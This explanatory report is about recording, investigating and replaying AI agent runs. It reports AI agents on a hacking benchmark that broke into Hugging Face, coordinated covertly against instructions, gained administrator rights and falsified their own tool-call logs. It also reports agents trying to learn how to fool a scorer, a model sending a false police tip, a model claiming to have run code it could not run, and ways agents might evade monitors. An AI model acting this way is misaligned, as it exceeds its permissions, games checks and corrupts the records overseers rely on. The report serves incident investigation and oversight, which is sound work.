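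The default settings leave out most of what an investigator needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes only two fields compulsory for every model call, the type of operation and the provider. It requires the seed if the request includes one, and recommends recording the temperature and the name of the model that responded. That name can be more specific than the one requested, such as "gpt-4-0613" for "gpt-4". Recording the messages sent to the model, its replies, its system instructions and its tool definitions is opt-in. An operator who accepts the defaults could learn how long step 14 took and how much text it used, but not what was on the catalogue page.

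OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists 50 fields, including the arguments and results of tool calls, the agent's version and the documents it retrieved. None of them records the agent's permissions, so an operator has to add a field for those. The format is also still changing. The project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports that it had no official release as of 21 August. Each trace should therefore include the version of the format it uses, or a later reader may misinterpret the fields.

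### How much storage it takes

Suppose the purchasing agent handles 200 requests a day, each taking 60 steps. Its instructions and tool definitions take up 12 kilobytes (KB), or about 12,000 characters. Each step adds 6 KB of new text, mostly tool results, and needs another 1 KB for times, settings and versions. Saving each piece of text once takes 12 + 60 × 7 = 432 KB per request.

Saving the full context at every step takes far more space, because each context repeats nearly all of the one before. The 60 contexts add up to 60 × 12 + 6 × (0 + 1 + … + 59) = 11,340 KB, and this total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Images of catalogue pages can take even more space. The last row of the table assumes 20 images per run at 2 megabytes (MB) each.

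| What the operator saves | One run | One day | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each piece of text once | 0.43 MB | 86 MB | 16 GB |
| The same, plus the full context at every step | 11.8 MB | 2.4 GB | 430 GB |
| Each piece of text once, plus page images | 40 MB | 8.1 GB | 1.5 TB |

Even the largest of these totals fits on one ordinary hard disk. The log needs to store each piece of text only once, provided it also records every cut or summary the software made to the context. An investigator can then rebuild any context exactly. Identical page images also need to be stored only once.

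Recording takes very little time. Chawla and Koul measured a median of 23 microseconds per boundary. The purchasing agent makes one model call and one tool call per step, and crosses about 120 boundaries in a run, so recording them all would take about 3 milliseconds. In Chawla and Koul's tests, each boundary added at most 1.44 KB to the store, but their agents took only three steps each and used a simulated model. A single catalogue page can be much larger than 1.44 KB.

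### Protecting the record

An agent that can edit its own log can damage the evidence, either by clumsily clearing out old files or by covering up a mistake. Investigators of a real incident have had to deal with falsified records. The program that writes the log should therefore run separately from the agent, under its own credentials, and save to storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones. A recorder between the agent and the model, like the one behind TraceElephant, is already in a suitable position.

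Chaining makes later changes detectable. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint under a sound hash function. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the records of a run, the recorder calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint depends on the current record and on the previous fingerprint. If someone edits the record of step 14 to show a pack size of 100, h₁₄ no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint up to h₆₀.

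Someone with control of the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint after the edit, or delete the last ten records and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. To guard against both, the recorder can regularly send the latest fingerprint and the number of records to a system that the log's administrators don't control. An auditor can then check the log against those copies. Even an intact chain shows only that nobody changed the records after the recorder wrote them. If the agent wrote "compared with past orders" without comparing anything, the chain preserves that false statement. The tool log is better evidence, because a real comparison would appear there as a request to the order database.

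### Privacy, redaction and retention

A complete trace also stores a lot of private information. OpenTelemetry warns that messages to and from a model are likely to contain personal data. The purchasing agent's context might hold a nurse's name and phone number or the password to a supplier account, and every step that saves the context copies that information again.

Chawla and Koul's tool removes secrets before it writes anything to storage, so they never reach the log or its backups. But nobody can undo a bad redaction. A filter that deletes long strings of digits in case they are card numbers may also delete a part number that could explain an order. Replacing each sensitive value with a consistent placeholder loses less information, because an investigator can still see that the same person approved two orders without learning who it was.

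Deleting a name from a chained record breaks the chain, just as tampering would. One solution is to encrypt personal details under a separate key and calculate the fingerprints from the encrypted text. The operator can later make the details unreadable by destroying the key, without breaking the chain.

The operator should keep records for longer than errors usually take to surface. Someone will notice a mistaken order for 4,000 filters on delivery, but a small overcharge on every order might go unnoticed until the annual audit. Once someone reports an anomaly, the operator should stop deleting records of the bad run and of normal runs from the same period, because the investigator will need to compare them.

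### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. A provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses it.

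Providers have to build in the logging. Under Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), they must also keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar six-month duty under Article 26. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, notes that the ten-year period in Article 18 applies to a system's documentation, not its logs.

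These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many high-risk systems, and some online copies of the Act still show that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

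The amending law did not change the wording of the three logging provisions, but it lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products whose own safety laws give equal protection (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also lets the AI Office, the EU's central supervisor, order the operators it oversees to keep any data needed to check compliance.

An agent that buys air filters is probably not high-risk, so the hospital would have no duty to log it under Article 12. Even where the article applies, it doesn't explicitly require logs to include prompts, contexts or model versions. It specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who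 verified the result. Technical standards may add detail for other systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A company could therefore comply with Article 12 and still lack the context it needs to investigate a bad order.

### Complete logs that nobody can read

At 1,500 characters a minute, reading one purchasing run takes about four hours. Reading all 200 runs from one day would take about 100 people a full working day. Nobody will do that, so a log is useful mainly if investigators can search it. Consistent labels for runs, steps, agents and suppliers take almost no effort to record and are tedious to reconstruct later.

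Searching helps less when agents exchange messages that people can't follow. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that communication between agents may drift "beyond human legibility". They also describe how agents could evade monitoring by hiding signals in ordinary-looking text, and how oversight could become overloaded before anyone can intervene. They present these as possible failures and don't estimate how common they are. A log would preserve such messages but wouldn't make them easier to understand. Operators can reduce the problem by requiring agents to pass important facts in fixed fields, such as "pack size: 100", which a program can check.

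Logs also tend to cover only one organisation. If the purchasing agent negotiates with the supplier's sales agent, the hospital can record every message it sends and receives, but the sales agent's context and instructions stay with the supplier. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation loses direct control over the whole system once agents from several organisations share an environment. Before anything goes wrong, the hospital would need to sign an agreement with the supplier that both will keep traces, label shared transactions with the same identifier and hand over the relevant records after an anomaly.

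## Finding the affected runs and reconstructing events

After an anomaly, an investigator should establish what happened, in how many runs and in what order before asking why, because a plausible cause in the first bad run can mislead. A maintenance manager who sees only the order for 4,000 filters may blame the supplier's confusing page, but rewriting that page will fix very little if the same misreading turns up in orders from nine suppliers.

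### Preserving evidence and building a timeline

The investigator first copies everything that might change, including the trace, the agent's stored memory, its instructions and the supplier's page. They hash each copy, store the copies securely and work on duplicates. If possible, this should happen before any repairs, because repairs destroy evidence. Restarting a server can clear its temporary files, and correcting the agent's instructions overwrites the text it was following. If the agent is still doing harm, stopping it comes first, but cutting off its access usually preserves more evidence than rebuilding the system.

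The timeline starts with records the agent couldn't alter. For the filter order, these are the supplier's confirmation, the hospital's payment records and the log kept by the program that carries out tool calls. Each entry needs a source and a time, with all times in one time zone.

The investigator compares the transcript with the timeline only after building the timeline from other records. If the supplier has an order that matches no step in the transcript, part of the transcript may be missing, or something other than the agent may have placed the order. If a step left no trace outside the transcript, it may never have happened. Starting from the transcript is riskier because it seems complete, which makes it easy to interpret the other records to fit it.

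Investigators can estimate some missing times. If the agent saw a clock reading of 09:00 at step 10 and 09:40 at step 30, step 14 probably happened at about 09:08. This assumes every step took equally long, so one slow web page could make the estimate wrong by many minutes.

### Searching for similar runs

The investigator can now look for the same error in other runs. Having a language model read all of them is slow and expensive, so the search usually has two stages. A simple filter, such as a text search, picks out suspicious runs, and a model then reads only those. For the purchasing agent, the filter might flag every run where the agent noted a pack size of 1 and the catalogue page contained "pack", "box" or "case". The model is given a written definition of the error and must quote the passage that shows it, so that a person can check the result. Filtering matters more as the number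 of runs grows. Anthropic's investigation of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, for example, covered 481 million transcripts.

Both stages miss affected runs. Suppose the agent has completed 40,000 runs and misread the pack size in 1 in 200 of them (the error's prevalence). The filter flags 3,000 runs, including 80 per cent of the affected ones (its recall). The model correctly identifies 90 per cent of the affected runs it reads and wrongly labels 2 per cent of the others as affected.

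| | Affected runs | Unaffected runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 200 | 39,800 |
| Flagged by the filter | 160 | 2,840 |
| Accepted by the model | 144 | 57 |

The search returns 201 runs, almost exactly the true number of affected runs, but 57 of them are unaffected, and the search misses 56 that are affected. Checking the 201 by hand removes the false alarms but doesn't recover any of the missing runs. A better model wouldn't help much, because the filter excludes 40 of the missing runs before the model can read them.

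A real investigator doesn't know the filter's recall, and the simplest way to estimate it is to read a random sample of the unflagged runs. In this example, 40 of the 37,000 unflagged runs are affected, or about one in 925. A sample of 500 would contain no affected runs 58 per cent of the time, and the investigator could then conclude only that the filter had probably missed fewer than about 220. A sample of 5,000 is more useful. If it contains five affected runs, the best estimate is 37 misses, with a plausible range of about 12 to 86. Reading 5,000 runs by hand would take about 20,000 hours, so a model has to read these as well, and the investigator should raise the estimate to allow for affected runs the model overlooks.

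A second filter based on different information can give an estimate with less work. Suppose the text search leads to 150 confirmed cases, a search of returned deliveries leads to 60, and 45 cases appear in both. The text search caught 45 of the 60 cases found through returns, which suggests a recall of 75 per cent and a true total of about 200. This method works only if the two filters miss different things. If neither can detect small errors that nobody noticed or returned, the estimated total will be too low.

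Investigators can use an existing tool for the reading stage, such as Docent, which the non-profit research lab Transluce released in 2025. A user loads a collection of transcripts and describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and a language model looks for examples and groups similar ones. This helps when investigators don't yet know which words to search for, but they still have to measure the model's recall for each new question.

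Transluce also used Docent in an outside investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model, and found that the model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Transluce didn't need OpenAI's records because it could generate its own conversations with the model. New conversations can show how a model tends to behave, but they can't be used to reconstruct a past incident inside a company.

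### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

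The investigators first had to find the affected runs. OpenAI initially provided about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the step in the transcripts that had produced each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 attack-related messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the attack.

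OpenAI solved this with a much simpler filter, searching for every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, which brought METR's total to about 1,300. When METR drew another 100 messages, it found the exact step for 93 and the likely agent for six more. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true untraced rate of about 5%. The test also can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere, although METR's other searches suggest this was rare.

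The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual steps. METR estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, as in the 09:08 estimate above. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without one.

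Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). METR therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time. The model explained each possible example and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, and summarised them for the investigators.

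The results depended heavily on how METR defined the behaviour. One search found that at least 20 per cent of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50 per cent. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed a type of tampering that a later, more specific search found.

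In that type of tampering, agents falsified the records of their own tool calls. In one transcript, the agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such changes in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, and its search missed at least one known case. All of the changes it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, which made it harder to check the transcripts against records that the agents couldn't reach.

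The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By the 19th, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they could have edited or deleted messages. METR found only failed attempts to do this, but it had no transcripts from the 19th and no earlier copy of the board to show whether messages had been changed.

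The AI agents doing the analysis also made mistakes. One left out a lot of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, the model summarised this without making clear that it was deceptive. Using GPT-5.6 Sol is also a concern because it accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

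The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. METR's broad findings are probably more reliable than its individual anecdotes, because many transcripts support the count of participants, while an anecdote may depend on one summary that nobody verified.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It covers a longer period, from the first signs in spring to the company's response, and includes a timeline. Where the two reports describe the same events, the times they give agree closely.

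| Event (times in UTC) | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shares working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | 09:41 | About 09:40 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data, 11 July | 04:38 | About 04:40 |
| An agent first runs its own command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 16:07 | About 16:00 |

The agreement is reassuring, but the two accounts aren't fully independent because METR took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. They also differ on how many credentials the agent found, since METR mentions two and OpenAI lists 14.

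OpenAI and METR disagree more seriously about the falsified records. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their logs, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if OpenAI hadn't noticed those cases, or if its graders and monitors use a different log, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain the difference. METR's claim is better supported because METR describes specific examples.

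The reports also differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions. METR says the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

Nearly all of METR's transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so METR couldn't compare those agents with the tens of thousands of others in the same tests. OpenAI had records of both groups. It found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 22 per cent that none of its models had ever solved. This gives investigators a specific cause to test, but it doesn't prove that unsolvable tasks caused the behaviour.

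OpenAI's report also shows how an organisation can find part of an incident and stop looking. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using internal software as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to that software. The responders took the software offline, preserved its storage and fixed the vulnerability, but the response leaders didn't realise how significant the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had set up a new board by the next day.

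OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after it ended. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among preserved files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's server and the same third-party storage account in its records. Making the connection required information from both companies' logs.

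Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI's report also contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's includes specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. Outsiders therefore have less to check in OpenAI's account.

### The dispute over independence

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered OpenAI's response or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It also let METR quote directly from no more than 30 passages of the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before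 it acts.

Critics argue that an investigation should not count as independent when its subject controls the access and can edit the result, and that OpenAI could decline to invite outsiders next time. METR acknowledges this pressure and writes that worries about discouraging other companies from allowing investigations affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. It also says that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

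The critics' objection is strongest on what METR couldn't examine, such as the activity in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It is weaker on what METR did report, including the poor coverage of OpenAI's first selection and the altered transcripts. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they raised concerns, but all of this depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

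The Decoder reported that METR had proposed a more regular process in July, in which companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

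### Searching before an alarm

The investigations of the Hugging Face attack began only after an alarm, but some harmful actions never raise one. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to press reports, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

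Investigators who wait for an alarm can take a long time to find an action like this, because a message in a spam folder is unlikely to prompt a complaint. Random checks wouldn't help much either, since reading 1 per cent of all runs has only a 1 per cent chance of finding a single affected run. A filter that uses little compute and covers every run would be more likely to work. For example, it could flag every run in which an agent submits a form to an outside website, and a model could read those runs the same day.

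OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, when it already knew the signs of the attack. In October, METR reported that two researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR also argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

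## Replaying a run and measuring how often the behaviour recurs

Once investigators know which runs went wrong and in what order events happened, they can run the agent again in two ways. In a replay, software feeds the agent its recorded model responses and tool results, so the run passes through the same states and again ends in an order for 4,000 filters. This lets an investigator examine one run closely and test changes from a fixed state. In resampling, the model generates new responses, and the run may well end in an order for 40 filters instead. Repeating this many times shows how often the agent makes the mistake.

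Confusing the two can lead to false reassurance. A developer who reruns the purchasing agent, gets an order for 40 filters and closes the case has resampled the run only once. If the agent makes the mistake in 1.5 per cent of runs, a single rerun has a 98.5 per cent chance of producing the correct order even if nothing has been fixed.

### Why a model's responses vary

Two runs can differ partly because of the random draw. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, because the software then always picks the most probable fragment, but Anthropic warns developers that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". Microsoft doesn't guarantee identical responses even when the seed and the provider's reported configuration are the same.

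Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the remaining variation mainly to rounding and server load. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. Subtracting first gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every fragment of text it produces. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may split these sums differently when the batch size changes. The purchasing agent's response can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the server.

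Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large calculation 1,000 times on a chip that does many calculations at once, and every result was identical to the last bit. This counts against a popular explanation of why reruns differ, which is that such chips finish their calculations in an unpredictable order.

The lab also asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

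Rounding matters most when the model is nearly undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility*, which measured token probabilities on several types of chip, found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. One changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Responses typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

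These differences add up over a long run. Suppose each step has a 0.98 probability of matching the original, provided all the earlier steps matched. All 60 steps then match with probability 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30. About 77 per cent of reruns would reach step 14 in the original state, and 55 per cent would reach step 31. For a 95 per cent chance of repeating the whole run, each step would have to match with a probability of about 0.9991.

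Real steps aren't equally uncertain, and many mismatches are harmless changes of wording, so an investigator should measure how often actions match. Shah (2026) does this in *Causal Agent Replay* instead of assuming that a rerun is faithful, using a tool that reports the proportion of matching actions.

### Making the model repeatable

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26.

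LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent when SGLang, a program for serving language models, runs in deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends this mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Users can also set a seed for each request, which makes the random draws repeatable at temperatures above zero.

One request that needs repeatable results can slow down the others on the same server. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, the server normally produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 if one request needed the repeatable mode. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size and goes back to redo text whenever the recheck gives a different result. More than half of the requests never needed any text redone. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a variant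 that uses less computation because it rechecks a token only when the leading candidates have close scores.

*CoRun* (2026) pads the calculations so that their dimensions don't depend on other users' requests. On three models, each of 32 prompts produced the same tokens and probabilities whether it ran alone or in a batch. But the responses were at most eight tokens long, so the test couldn't show whether longer responses also match.

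Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse calculations from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four repeatable configurations of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four gave identical scores for the next token in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test. Any difference, down to the last bit, counted as a mismatch, so many of these mismatches wouldn't have changed the text.

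Qin and colleagues built a system that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, and they proved that it gives repeatable results under stated assumptions. The guarantee doesn't extend across different hardware or software versions. A hospital that uses a hosted model can't choose its kernels, but if it ran a model on its own computer, it could handle one request at a time with a fixed seed, which Shah found was enough for exact repetition.

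### What an exact replay requires

A replay avoids these problems because it takes the model's responses from the trace. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a program that restarts the agent's own software and intercepts each request for a model response or tool result. If the request matches the next one in the trace, the program returns the recorded result. Otherwise it stops and reports the mismatch. They give four conditions for this to work.

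| Condition | How a replay of the filter order could break it |
|---|---|
| The task, starting state, code and settings are unchanged. | The hospital has since rewritten the agent's instructions. |
| The agent's own software always does the same thing with the same state and inputs. | The software shuffles search results before the model sees them. |
| The trace contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. | Nobody recorded the clock reading behind the delivery date. |
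| The replay checks the position and content of each request before returning a result, then checks each rebuilt step. | The agent asks for one catalogue page and receives the recording of another. |

Luan and colleagues tested the tool on 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems, all using the same model at temperature zero. The tool rebuilt the steps before each failure exactly, then let the model continue from the step where the failure occurred. The original failure recurred in 81 per cent of these attempts, compared with 68 per cent when the whole task was run again from the start. The advantage was about 26 percentage points when the tool could rebuild at least nine steps, but 10 points when it could rebuild two or three.

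These figures depend on a language model's judgement of whether two failures were the same. People who checked the judgements confirmed errors in an estimated 3 per cent and were unsure about a further 4 per cent. The live part of a run also depends on outside services. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but refused the later one because it had received too many requests.

A replay reproduces what the agent saw but doesn't repeat the agent's effects on the outside world. For example, replaying the supplier's confirmation won't order another 4,000 filters. If the run then continues live and the agent looks up the new order, the supplier's system won't have one. A live step could also place a real order, so the investigator needs a test copy of the ordering system.

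### Testing new code on an old run

An investigator can use Chawla and Koul's tool to test whether a new safeguard would have stopped the order. In what they call cut-point replay, some boundaries return their recorded outputs and others run live with new code. The tool numbers each use of a boundary, so the third model call in the replay receives the third recorded response.

Suppose the hospital adds a rule that blocks orders above 500 items. The tool would return the recorded responses up to the order form, then run the new rule on the recorded quantity. The model could respond live to the refusal. This would let the hospital test the rule on the actual bad order without waiting for the agent to repeat its mistake.

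Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents. In one, an agent sold about $190,000 of shares in response to a request for about $1,000. In all six cases the cut-point test rejected the original code and accepted the corrected version. A simpler test that returned every recorded output, including the tool's, rejected both versions because the corrected code never ran. The incidents used simulated models, and the same people wrote the faults, corrections and tests. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it would catch errors in real systems.

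The tool raises an error if the new run uses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the original did, but it doesn't detect when the same calls happen in a different order. Luan and colleagues' tool detects reordering because it checks the position and content of every request.

### What counts as the same run

Rerunning an agent's recorded actions may not reproduce everything, even when no model is involved. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated environment with apps such as email and a phone. They reran the agent's archived code unchanged, so any difference had to come from the environment. They first used the declared settings, then added a step that reset the random-number generator before each interaction. The table shows how many runs matched under three definitions of "the same".

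| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Test verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One run did not finish within the time limit. With the declared settings, 25 runs failed the strictest check because the expiry times of login tokens differed, but 24 of these still ended with the right database changes and verdict. Four other runs printed the right text and received the right verdict, but their databases really did differ, which a comparison of only the text and verdict would have missed.

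Two reconstructions can pass all three checks and still behave differently if the run continues. One run passed under both procedures, so Liu and Lu made the same extra request for a password-reset code in each reconstruction. The printed responses matched, but the codes in the databases differed because the random-number generators were at different points in their sequences. Setting both generators to the same point removed the difference.

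Both reset codes were valid, so this difference was harmless, but another test on the same run had a clearer effect. After a logout, one reconstruction let the agent add to a playlist with an earlier login token, while the other blocked this. The second reconstruction had produced the same token at every login, so the logout cancelled the earlier one too. Liu and Lu used one old version of AppWorld, and many of the tasks were related, so these counts don't show how common such problems are elsewhere.

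Investigators also need to define what counts as the same behaviour when they resample. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes treating two results as equivalent if they agree on the properties that later steps use. For the purchasing agent, a recurrence might be any order in which it treats a pack as a single item, however it words its reasoning. Investigators should settle the definition before looking at the new runs, because it is tempting to stretch it to include a strange result.

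### Estimating the rate

Suppose the investigator gives the agent the original request and catalogue page in 200 fresh runs, and it makes the mistake in three. The estimated rate is 1.5 per cent. With so few failures, the usual textbook margin of error would give a range of −0.2 to 3.2 per cent, which includes impossible rates. Luan and colleagues and Shah use the Wilson interval, which avoids this:

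(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For three failures in 200 runs, the interval is about 0.5 to 4.3 per cent. It applies only to this request and this page, so it doesn't conflict with a rate of 1 in 200 across all the agent's work.

Even if 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, 300 runs would contain no failures about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An agent that handles 200 similar requests a day could therefore be making two bad orders daily.

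By the same calculation, the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure is roughly three divided by the true failure rate.

| True rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Testing for rare mistakes can be expensive. The purchasing agent's 60 contexts total about 11 million characters, or roughly 2.8 million tokens. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give a price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so 3,000 runs would cost about $34,000 before any discount for repeated text. Stopping each run once the agent has noted the pack size at step 14 would reduce that to about $2,100, but the shorter runs wouldn't show how often a later check catches the mistake.

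You can learn very little from a single rerun when outcomes vary this much. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. The tasks were hard (only 64 of the original 600 runs succeeded), so many of those successes were probably due to luck.

Chance also limits what anyone can explain about an individual run. If two runs first differ in the random draw at step 14, nothing earlier in them explains why only one failed. The investigator can still ask why the chance of failure was 1.5 per cent instead of almost zero.

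### Varying one condition at a time

To find out what affects the rate, the investigator changes one condition and keeps the others fixed. In this invented example, the agent completes 1,000 runs under each condition.

| Condition | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original page and request | 15 | 0.9–2.5% |
| Request reworded | 14 | 0.8–2.3% |
| Pack size printed beside the price | 1 | 0.02–0.6% |
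| Price raised to a typical level for a pack of 100 | 2 | 0.1–0.7% |

The wording of the request makes no detectable difference. Moving the pack size or raising the price removes nearly all the failures, which suggests that the mistake happens mainly when a low price and a distant pack size occur together. This pattern doesn't show what happens inside the model, but the hospital could use it by requiring a second check on any page with both features.

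The investigator controlled the page, so the result is better evidence of a cause than a pattern in old logs. In the logs, all the low prices might come from one supplier whose pages have some other problem. Running the conditions in random order also helps, because a change to the model halfway through the test would then affect every condition.

Small samples can hide such effects. With 200 runs per condition, the investigator might see three failures on the original page and none on the revised one. Even if the layout made no difference, three failures would all fall on the original page one time in eight. In the larger test, a split of 15 to 1 or more in that direction would occur by chance only about once in 3,900 tests.

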